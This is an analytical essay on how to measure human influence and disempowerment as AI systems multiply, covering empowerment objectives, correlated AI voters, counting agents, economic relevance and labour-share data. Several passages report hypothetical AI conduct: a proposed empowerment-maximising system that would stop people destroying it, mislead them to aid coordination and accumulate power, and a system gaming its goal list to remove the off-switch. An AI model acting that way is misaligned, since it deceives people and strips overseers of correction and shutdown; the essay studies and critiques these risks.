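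They also asked 18 people to try it alongside an untrained assistant whose suggestions had a length limit. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use the empowering assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it also made fewer suggestions, and they were about half as long, so some participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The study didn't measure how much influence participants had over their programs, and all the problems came from programming competitions, where everyone agrees on what the program should do.

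Empowering one person may also reduce someone else's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment. In 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had moved at random. In one layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would never have helped the user.

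Assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help with it were no safer, disempowering the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts. The figure was highest when they could freeze the bystander in place, which an empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to do. Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had previously been disempowered, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Experiments on a small grid can't show how often real assistants would disempower bystanders, but a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the only meeting room would cause colleagues the same kind of loss.

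Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone affected and gives more weight to those with less power. It can be set so that no gain to a given number of other people justifies taking away a person's last choice between two options. The work is theoretical so far. Heitzig and Potham derive some predictions mathematically from simple models and offer others as conjectures.

Several predictions are encouraging. A system that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, but the proposed system would stop adding options once people began to choose badly. It would also ask for confirmation when someone might have given an order by mistake. In one model, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks once and then obeys.

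Others are less so. The system would usually let people pause it, but would probably stop them from destroying it, because they would lose its help for good. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. It might also gain more power than it gave to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of this is undesirable, since the system would do these things only where they increased human power by their measure. That is hard to accept for the false beliefs. People who cooperate because a machine has misled them may achieve more of their goals, but they are no longer basing their decisions on the facts.

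Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues don't regard any of the measures they studied as a safe objective by itself. They warn that a system that maximises people's ability to achieve goals could game the list of goals. If the list left out switching the system off, for example, the system could take away people's ability to do that without lowering its score.

### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without influencing anything. The political philosopher Brian Barry discussed this in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* According to *Power and Luck* (2012), which criticises how he draws the distinction, Barry takes power to be the ability to move outcomes towards what one wants. People who would have got the outcome they wanted anyway are lucky. Dahl's father isn't powerful in Barry's sense either, because he moves his son's behaviour away from what he wants. Barry's "power"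 is therefore narrower than influence and closer to control.

Suppose an AI system runs a town, and most residents get what they want in 95 of its 100 decisions. If the system would have made the same decisions whatever the residents did, they had no influence. In a neighbouring town, most residents get what they want in only 60 of 100 decisions, but would have got it in only 40 if they had kept quiet. They have more influence than residents of the first town, even though they get what they want less often. A satisfaction survey would show which town was happier, but it would not measure this difference in influence.

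A system that predicts what residents want and provides it is harder to classify. They would have got something else if they had wanted something else, so their success isn't a coincidence. Whether they have influence depends on how the system makes its predictions. If it uses what they buy and write, their actions change its decisions, though they may not know or intend this. If it happens to share their tastes, they get what they want by luck rather than through influence.

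Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring deployed AI systems by comparing how often people achieve their goals with how often the same outcomes would satisfy a goal picked at random. In the first town, this comparison could make luck look like influence, because the system's decisions would match residents' goals much more often than random goals, even if nobody's actions had any effect. The mathematics excludes this case by assuming that the AI system has no access to the person's goal and that the goal affects events only through her actions. These assumptions may not hold for a system that already knows or shares her tastes.

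Residents could avoid this problem by asking for things that the system cannot predict. They might pick 40 minor matters with two acceptable options each, such as the colour of a bus shelter, toss a coin for each one and petition for whichever option wins. They would get about 20 of the 40 if they had no influence, and nearly all of them if they had a great deal. This would measure their influence only over minor matters, and they might not have the same influence over major ones such as taxes.

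## Absolute and relative influence as AI agents multiply

The residents of an AI-run town might win more of their petitions every year while AI agents come to win a hundred times as many. The residents would gain absolute influence, measured by what they themselves can do or obtain, but lose relative influence, measured by their share of a total that includes AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in each of the three systems they discuss. In the economy, relative disempowerment means people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power while their share of economic influence shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

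| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People prosper, but AI systems command most resources and make most of the decisions | AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities |
| Culture | Human art flourishes in niches while AI systems produce most of what people read and watch | People can no longer understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
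| State | Crime falls and public services improve, but citizens have less and less say | People can't follow the laws without AI, and the state treats human input as a source of error or a threat |

Their example for culture is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have let artists make more elaborate traditional work, digital media have spread cultural knowledge, and ties between tribes have grown stronger. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the states that surround them.

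Kulveit and colleagues' labels "relative" and "absolute" disempowerment don't quite match relative and absolute measures of influence. In the state they call relatively disempowering, protests and public consultations achieve less than they used to, which is an absolute loss of influence for citizens, whoever else has gained. What they call absolute disempowerment in the economy is largely a loss of welfare. In their paper, "relative" and "absolute" often mean something closer to "mild" and "severe", so a claim that people are only relatively disempowered still needs checking against what they could do before.

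### Income and land

Suppose people receive 95 of the 100 units of income in an economy, and AI systems control the other 5. Human income grows by 3% a year and the whole economy by 30%. After ten years people have

$$95 \times 1.03^{10} \approx 128$$

units, which is 34% more than they started with. But the economy has grown to about 1,379 units, so their share has fallen from 95% to about 9%.

If producers could make more of everything at the same cost, people could buy a third more than before, whatever their share of total income. But nobody can make much more land. Suppose everyone, human or AI, spends a fifth of their income on renting it. Each then gets land in proportion to income, and the human share of land falls from 95% to about 9%. People pay 34% more in rent for about a tenth as much land, because AI systems' spending has pushed up the rent on a given plot nearly fourteenfold.

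Whether people can still afford a better life overall depends on how much of their budget goes on land. If everyone always spends the same fraction $f$ of their income on it, and other prices stay the same, people's real income changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1.34}{13.8^{f}}$$

If people spend a fifth of their income on land, this comes to 0.80, so they are 20% poorer in real terms although they earn a third more. If they spent only a twentieth on land, they would be 18% richer. They break even when they spend about 11%. The example also assumes that people don't own the land. If they owned all of it, the rent alone would bring them about 276 units.

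This is how a loss of share can become an absolute loss, and it matches one route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. They also suggest that markets might stop making resource-intensive goods for humans as the human share of spending shrinks, but a smaller share alone wouldn't cause that. A bakery that could make a living when its customers had 95 units to spend should manage when they have 128, unless its rent and electricity bills have risen because AI firms want the same sites and power. So this second route seems to depend on scarcity too.

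Absolute levels generally matter for goods that producers can make more of, while relative shares matter for scarce goods, contests and votes. A patient who needs an antibiotic has to be able to buy it, however many doses others could afford. For residents fighting a planning application, the other side's spending matters too. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the legal spending, residents who spend 10 units against a developer's 10 have an even chance. If they later spend 30 and the developer spends 270, their chance falls to 10%, even though their budget has tripled. Many goods are partly expandable and partly scarce. Builders can produce more houses, for example, but only a limited number can have a view of the same lake.

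### One million humans and 100 million AI voters

A group's share of the votes is surprisingly uninformative by itself, even though voting seems to be the clearest case in which shares matter. Suppose one million humans and 100 million AI systems each have a vote in an election between two options. The humans, who make up about 1% of the electorate, all vote the same way.

Suppose that each AI system votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. The AI votes nearly cancel out, because the margin among them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100{,}000{,}000} = 10{,}000$ and so will rarely exceed 30,000. The humans' million votes equal a hundred standard deviations, so if the humans are unanimous they are almost always decisive, in the sense that the result would have gone the other way if they had all switched. Even if they divided 51% to 49%, the human majority would get its way about 98%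 of the time.

Now suppose the AI voters are copies of one system and all vote alike. The humans have the same share of the votes as before, but they are never decisive, because the AI voters' margin is always 100 million.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how strongly the AI votes correlate. A correlation of 0 means that one AI system's vote gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always agree. If every pair among $N$ AI voters has the same correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of their margin is

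$$\sqrt{N + N(N-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between AI votes | Standard deviation of the AI margin | How often the humans are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Almost always |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | About 68% of the time |
| 0.01 | 10 million | About 8% |
| 0.4 | 63 million | About 1% |
| 1 | 100 million | Never |

The middle percentages are approximate because they also depend on the shape of the distribution. But with 100 million AI systems, a correlation far too small to notice between any two of them is enough for them to match the whole human bloc.

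The humans' power also depends on correlation, since their unanimous votes are perfectly correlated. If each human also voted by coin toss, the margin among humans would typically be about 1,000, and reversing all their votes would change the result only about 6% of the time.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found that in United States and European elections, a single voter's chance of deciding the outcome falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters. A hundred times as many voters would therefore cut it to about a hundredth. The Banzhaf index assumes that people vote as if by tossing coins, in which case the chance would fall only with the square root of the number of voters, and the same increase would cut it to a tenth. The chance falls faster in practice because large elections are close less often than the coin-toss model predicts.

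They also describe a slightly more realistic model, in which everyone has the same chance of voting for a party, but that chance varies around 50% with a standard deviation of, say, five percentage points. If the AI voters follow this model, the correlation between any two of their votes is 0.01, and the humans are decisive about 8% of the time. Gelman and colleagues think even this model is too simple for real elections, but it shows that a small shared influence on the AI voters is enough to end the humans' near-certain victory.

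### How alike AI systems are

Researchers have mostly measured correlation between AI systems on questions with a right answer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether to approve or reject items such as solutions to mathematics problems and computer code. They estimated the correlation between the underlying leanings that produced the votes. The median was 1.00 when they asked the same model several times, with some randomness in its replies, and the average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

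Extra voters add little when models are this correlated. By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is right 80% of the time and the correlation between models is 0.6, the majority of an unlimited number of them would be wrong about 14% of the time. One model alone would be wrong 20% of the time, and a majority of equally many independent models would almost never be wrong.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the same effect as a number of independent forecasters:

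$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

In one experiment, copies of a small language model bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would also be equivalent to about 1.4. A market of 40 agents did no better than one agent alone. Mixing models from different companies reduced the correlation to about 0.40. By the same formula, 100 million voters whose errors had a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to 2.5 independent voters.

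Part of the similarity comes from training models towards the kinds of replies people prefer, which tends to narrow their range of answers. Begin and colleagues compared versions of one model family before and after this training and found that the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. They tested only fairly small models on questions with two possible answers, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

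But larger models don't seem to be more independent of each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, which makes that result harder to interpret.

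*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much agreement counts as too much depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers include. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions by chance alone, and more often if the same questions are hard for both. These choices matter a great deal for deciding whether the AI industry is too uniform, but less for the million humans, who lose their influence whether the AI voters agree because of shared training or because they have all read the same convincing report.

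A greater difficulty is that an election about taxes has no answer key. AI agents that make the same mistakes in mathematics might still vote differently if they served different owners or had different instructions. We therefore can't infer from these studies what the correlation would be in a real vote, though they make complete independence look very unlikely.

Voting rules can also make the human share of the population irrelevant. If only humans may vote, they can be 1% of the population and still choose the government. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise defines influence without reference to shares, as people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. By that definition, people could keep their influence even if AI did nearly all the work in a society.

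### Counting AI agents

A relative measure of influence needs a total, and it isn't clear how to count AI agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a group of cheap open-source agents. Months later the FBI arrives, because something among these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The original assistant and its copies might be eighteen agents, one agent, or part of a larger agent that includes the other companies' models.

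The article distinguishes two kinds of identity that a legal system might need to establish. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who is responsible for it. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that penalties fall on whatever made the decision. The article illustrates thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame for everything. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law needs to treat them as two agents. If each twin is satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, the law should treat them as one.

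On this view, seventeen copies are one agent if they have a single goal, but it's hard to find out whether they do. Nobody can reliably read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Agents built on different models can work together, and one agent may have all its parts replaced over time. Some agents last for seconds and others for years, and a copy may inherit all of its original's memory or only some of it. Bales also notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that it's unclear how to count AI systems, but says this doesn't matter for his purposes. He assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether this would cause people to lose theirs, which could happen with a thousand cooperating systems as well as with one. The count does matter for working out what share of the population, or of the votes, is human.

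Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents act through "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate that it must use for any legally valid action. Its AI managers would need its money and computing power for their goals, so they would have a strong reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would tend to waste their resources and fail, so over time each surviving A-corp should behave like one agent. Treating each A-corp as one agent may work for lawsuits, but it would work poorly for elections, since a single AI system might be able to run a thousand A-corps, much as one person can own many companies today.

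Measuring resources instead of counting agents avoids part of the problem. If an agent that spends £1,000 a day splits into eighteen, they still spend £1,000 a day between them. But someone has to decide whether to count this as human or AI spending.

### AI agents that act for people

The electorate is 1% human if the 100 million AI voters are counted as outsiders. But if each of them votes on behalf of a different person and follows that person's wishes, every vote is in effect a human one.

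The idea of such delegates is older than the current technology. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018) describes "voting avatars" that learn a person's views from earlier choices and vote as a proxy. *Generative AI voting* (2024) compares simulated elections that include AI representatives with real ones. When some people abstain, the result can differ from what the full electorate would have chosen, and giving some abstainers an AI representative can bring it closer to that choice.

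An agent adds to a person's influence if it would have acted differently had that person wanted something else. Owning the agent doesn't guarantee this. Arbel and colleagues argue that when someone asks an agent to plan a poetry reading, its goals depend not only on what the user wants but also on its training, the developer's instructions and whatever it encounters along the way. It will also make many decisions the user never considered, such as whom to invite. An agent that would have voted the same way for any owner adds nothing to its owner's influence, even if the owner pays for it and is happy with the result.

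Most delegates will pass this test imperfectly, so it again matters whether their errors are correlated. Suppose a million people favour option A over option B by 52% to 48%, and all of them vote through AI delegates. If each delegate has an independent 10% chance of voting the wrong way, A's lead shrinks from 40,000 votes to about 32,000, but A still wins. If the delegates instead share a bias towards B, so that 10% of A's supporters have delegates who vote for B while all of B's supporters have faithful ones, A loses by 64,000 votes. Yet about 95% of the biased delegates vote as their owners wished, compared with 90% of those with independent errors. A person who checked only her own delegate would be unlikely to detect the shared bias.

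### The aristocracy in the industrial revolution

People who expect humans to lose most of their share of wealth and power often compare humanity to the landowning aristocracy in England and elsewhere during the industrial revolution. Matthew Barnett, who thought a world in which humans had less than 1% of income could be acceptable, uses the comparison to reassure people. The aristocracy's share fell, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, because the economy was growing. Many profited from industry, and some became industrialists. Most other people also became better off, which Barnett counts in favour of the change. He thinks AI systems might likewise have interests that deserve weight.

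The AI researcher Beren Millidge expects humans who own today's capital to have trouble keeping their share of an AI economy, much as aristocrats did during industrialisation. Before then, aristocrats owned most of the important capital, which was land, and dominated politics. Their early ownership didn't preserve their power, because most of the growth came from factories, railways and other new kinds of capital, often owned by newcomers. Within one or two centuries, the aristocracy had become a minor force.

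The two readings are compatible because Barnett measures absolute welfare and Millidge measures relative power. Millidge also thinks people might live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, so he and Barnett largely agree about what happened to the aristocrats and what might happen to us.

The comparison with the aristocracy is less reassuring if humans end up needing something that AI systems can outbid them for. Aristocrats owned their land, and industrialists didn't need to take most of it because factories produced far more per acre than farms did. In the land example, people rent from others and compete with bidders whose incomes grow much faster than theirs. The newcomers who displaced the aristocracy were also human and needed food and housing too, whereas an economy run for AI systems might have less reason to keep producing them.

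### Keeping the Earth and losing the galaxy

Bales describes a case in which absolute and relative human influence differ about as much as they could. Humans keep control of most of the Earth's resources and build a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. He suggests this might happen if the AI systems had vast ambitions but also a little concern for people, or if people had weapons destructive enough, and safe enough from a first attack, that taking the Earth wouldn't be worth the risk.

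In absolute terms, these humans could have as much influence over the Earth as people have today, or more. But their relative influence would be small, because they have one planet in a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars. Bales calls this lack of influence over the shape of civilisation "disenfranchisement". He leaves open whether it amounts to disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on how bad it would be.

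The baseline matters as much as the measure. People today have no influence over the rest of the galaxy, so they would lose none compared with the present. They would lose only the influence they might have had if they, or AI systems they built to act on their behalf, had settled the galaxy. Bales suggests that how serious this loss is depends on whether the AI civilisation is morally good and whether morality demands that as many resources as possible go to good ends. Someone who thinks one happy planet is enough will care much less about losing influence over the rest of the galaxy.

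Bales also distinguishes between judging such a world before and after it exists. He considers a related case in which humans and AI systems share a society and the AI systems have most of the influence. He thinks this arrangement could be just if the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people. But that wouldn't mean people should choose to create it. A government deciding today whether to allow billions of AI agents that might one day have a claim to vote would be deciding how large a share of influence humans should have. It could reasonably refuse to allow them, even if denying them a say would be wrong once they existed.

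## Economic and strategic relevance

An economy may have very little need for people who own a large share of it. Relevance, or what others would lose if people withdrew, therefore needs its own test. One can compare what an economy produces with people's work and what it would produce without it:

$$\text{relevance} = Y_{\text{with}} - Y_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and its machines could produce 40 by themselves. Twenty years later, AI has raised output to 1,000, and the machines could produce 995 by themselves.

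| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output with people's work | 100 | 1,000 |
| Output without it | 40 | 995 |
| Relevance | 60 | 5 |
| Relevance as a share of output | 60% | 0.5% |

Total output has grown tenfold, and what the machines could make alone has grown almost twenty-five-fold. People's relevance has fallen from 60 to 5, even if they work as hard and as well as before.

### What people could win by withdrawing

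Relevance limits what people can get by threatening to stop work. Before AI, employers would do better without their workers only if pay and other concessions cost more than 60 units. After AI, that limit falls to 5 units. Suppose workers demand a safety rule that would cost 1% of output. In the old economy, employers would probably accept the loss of 1 unit to end a general strike. In the new economy, the same rule would cost 10 units, so employers would lose less by letting everyone go.

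The ceiling also depends on how long the withdrawal lasts. Without people, the machines might produce only 600 units in the first month, but 995 once engineers had reorganised the factories. So strikers could do a lot of damage for a month. But a government deciding whether to build schools would look at the long-run figure, because children take many years to become workers.

People may have leverage only as a group, as with votes. If either of two technicians can restart a data centre, it stays shut only if both refuse to restart it.

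The force of a tax revolt depends on how much revenue the state would lose. Suppose the state takes a fifth of everything produced. If people stopped working, its revenue would fall from 20 to 8 in the old economy, and from 200 to 199 in the new one. The government would have to negotiate in the old economy but could wait in the new one.

Soldiers and police produce little that anyone could sell, so economic output is the wrong measure of what a ruler loses when they refuse to serve. A ruler who needs 100,000 soldiers to hold the capital is in serious trouble if 60,000 stay home. If he can hold it with armed drones and 300 technicians, he needs to keep only those 300 loyal. This would give the technicians enormous leverage, and everyone else would lose the leverage they had from being able to refuse.

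### An economy that wouldn't miss anyone

The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a similar result from a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as knowing how to do all useful work with computers. In his terms, work is a bottleneck if output can't keep growing without more of it, as may be true of producing energy. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary. As computing power grows, it eventually pays to automate every bottleneck, because leaving one to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

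$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, and $A$ converts computing power into output. Before AGI, people and computers make each other more productive. In this formula they only add to each other, so if everyone stopped working the economy would lose a fraction $H/(Q+H)$ of its output. That fraction approaches zero as $Q$ grows. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing power might eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, compared with $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ for a human brain. Eight billion brains would then contribute less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

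In this model, workers earn what it would cost to replace them with computing power, and total wages are at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, the economy could produce more by letting some people work as they used to in a zone without AGI. This argument fails if people in the zone would have to outbid AI firms for land or energy, though Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of both. People's relevance therefore disappears only as a share of output in his economy, while in the example above it also falls in absolute terms.

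*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) replies that the result changes if machines can never do one essential kind of physical work. In the paper's version of the model, workers then keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. That share could be as low as a tenth, even though output would fall to zero if they all stopped working. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to direct machines to do physical work too. The reply therefore requires essential work that can never be automated, and work that is only expensive to automate wouldn't be enough.

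### Owning without being needed

Margaret, a retired teacher, owns shares in a company that makes AI chips. She receives dividends and votes at the annual meeting, and her purchases affect what local shops stock. If she moved to a desert island, the company would make just as many chips. She has an income and some influence but no relevance to the company. Someone living on a state pension is in much the same position, except that their legal claim is on the state rather than a company.

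Such claims last only as long as somebody enforces them. A baker can deprive a shop of bread by staying home, without anyone's help, but if the chip company stops paying Margaret, she needs a court to rule in her favour and officials to carry out the ruling.

Shops need customers, but that may not keep people economically relevant. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of the US economy, but they add that consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. A particular shop may depend on Margaret's spending. But if the government gave her shares to a general, he would spend the dividends instead, and total sales across the economy might stay the same.

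### The intelligence curse

If people live on claims that others enforce, they depend on the enforcers having a reason to continue. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that states and firms look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A state that taxes earnings gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. Technology companies have given their staff free meals and laundry to keep competitors from hiring them away.

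AI that could do all the work people do would remove any financial incentive to invest in them. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse". They compare AI to oil because it takes a great deal of capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and those who do can earn money without a productive population.

Some jobs may survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may always want human teachers, for instance. Drago and Laine respond that schools will lack funding despite this preference if parents have no income and the state gains nothing from educated citizens.

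A harder objection to answer is that rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, and the younger workers who pay for pensions expect to receive them one day. Pensions therefore show that states support a minority whose work they don't need, but not that they would support a whole population on the same terms.

### What oil states show

Some governments already depend less on their people's work. A rentier state gets most of its income from selling a resource, usually oil, instead of taxing what its citizens earn. In many such states, people are poor and badly governed, a pattern known as the resource curse. If governments served people only because they needed their work, these states would all neglect their citizens.

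Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades afterwards. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the regional average. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 and stayed above the regional average, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

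Eibl and Hertog explain policies in oil states by what rulers think they must do to stay in power. Oman's sultan took over in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to fear an unhappy population. People there had influence because they could do harm, even though the government could sell oil without most of them. This fits the second of Drago and Laine's reasons, but it also means that a government's lack of need for people's work doesn't determine how it will treat them.

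Norway was already a long-established democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and its voters could decide what to do with the proceeds. By Drago and Laine's figures, it gets about 30% of state revenue from oil. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much revenue states get from AI companies as a sign of the intelligence curse, but this comparison shows that such revenue figures would be hard to interpret without knowing who controls the government. Norway also doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens economically at all, because most of its revenue still comes from sources other than oil and it still needs Norwegians to work.

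Political scientists still disagree about how much oil damages democracy, partly because comparing countries can give a different answer from following one country over time. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938, so oil can't have made it one, although the money may have helped it remain one.

AI might weaken people's position relative to their governments more than oil has. Oil states still need soldiers, police and officials, and their oil may run out, which gives them some reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine expect AI and robots to replace people in the army and the bureaucracy as well as the economy. A ruler facing a rebellion might then find it cheaper to suppress it by force than to placate people by building hospitals.

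### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

In a historical version of the same argument, people won political rights because rulers needed their taxes and military service. After ruling England without Parliament for eleven years, Charles I recalled it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women in 1918, after millions had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

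These cases fit the argument, but others don't. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Switzerland conscripted men but did not give women a national vote until 1971, although its economy depended on women's work. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history but gave its soldiers no free elections. A government that needs people evidently has a reason to bargain with them, but it may use force instead. People also sometimes win rights by persuading others that they deserve them.

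The history after mass armies declined is more encouraging. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers, so rights can outlast one of the needs that helped to produce them. But both countries still needed those men's work and taxes, and no large state has yet been able to do without its people's military service, work and taxes all at once.

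### Income from capital

Davidson thinks people could do well without being needed. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people will stop earning wages but points out that they will still own the AI systems and data centres. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners. If they earn wages, competition from newly built systems might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. If they earn more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

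In the 1,000-unit economy, a 50% tax on what the machines could produce by themselves would raise about 498 units, more than eight times what people's work added to the old economy. That revenue could make everyone far richer than before, even though people would be almost irrelevant to production.

How widely people share in that income depends on who owns the capital. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated. They note that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether AI income goes to foreign owners or to an AI that owns itself. Davidson's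 point that the income must go to some human would therefore offer little reassurance to people in a country that buys all its AI from abroad.

Growiec and colleagues think the most promising remedies are to give everyone a stake in capital such as computing power and robots, or to pay everyone a basic income from taxes on capital. Davidson similarly suggests that the state could give people money from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that the state wouldn't have to redistribute income every year. He agrees that by default only a small fraction of people would own much. He thinks this makes the concentration of power among humans the main danger, but he doesn't think it shows that all humans would lose their power.

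Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on a state willing to enforce them. He also doubted that people could keep their share of a rapidly changing economy just by owning a bit of every existing company, a difficulty the aristocracy faced when new industries overtook land. Davidson suggested in response that AI systems could invest for people as venture capitalists do now, which he thought would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned. He also asked why the state would matter more than it does today, when property already depends on it completely, but granted that it would matter more for people who lived on redistributed taxes.

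The withdrawal test suggests an answer to his question. A government that seized everyone's savings today would face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might refuse to help. A general strike would reduce output by 60% in the old economy but by only half a percent in the new one. The law protecting savings might be the same in both, but the government would lose much less by breaking it in the new economy.

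Some owners would have other protection, because officials own property too and investors won't finance new data centres if they expect the government to take them. But this protects a billionaire with money to invest much better than it protects Margaret. A government could keep every promise to the few hundred people who finance its computing power and still stop paying pensions.

### What labour statistics show about relevance

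Workers in the United States received 53.0% of the output of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau will publish a revised figure on 8 December. It first reported 52.8% for the second quarter but has since revised the underlying data, so the difference isn't evidence of a rise. On a broader measure, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This year may be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

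Workers' share of income began to fall long before today's AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that their share of non-farm business income peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the fall from 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The decline is not limited to the United States. *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (UN News, 2024) reports an International Labour Organization finding that labour income worldwide grew by 53% over the period studied, five percentage points less than productivity.

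In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes recent productivity gains mostly to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. He says the effect of AI so far has been greater concentration among firms, and he sees no reason why workers’ share of income should stop falling at 50%. If he is right, the record low isn't evidence that AI has made workers dispensable, though AI could push the share lower.

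Employment figures don't show large-scale replacement either. In the year to the third quarter, output in non-farm businesses rose 2.3% while hours worked rose only 0.2%, so firms got more output from about the same amount of work. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation. Hiring was weak in September, according to Roytburg, while the building of data centres supported jobs in construction and manufacturing. Totals like these can hide losses in particular jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes signs of falling demand for early-career writers.

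Even a perfect measure of the labour share wouldn't measure relevance. The table compares two economies in which workers receive 60% of income. In one, output is $K^{0.4}L^{0.6}$, a standard textbook formula in which production requires both labour $L$ and capital $K$. In the other, output is the sum of separate contributions from labour and capital, as in Restrepo's model.

| Who stops working | Output lost if labour and capital need each other | Output lost if they simply add |
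|---|---|---|
| 1% of workers | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Half of them | 34% | 30% |
| All of them | 100% | 60% |

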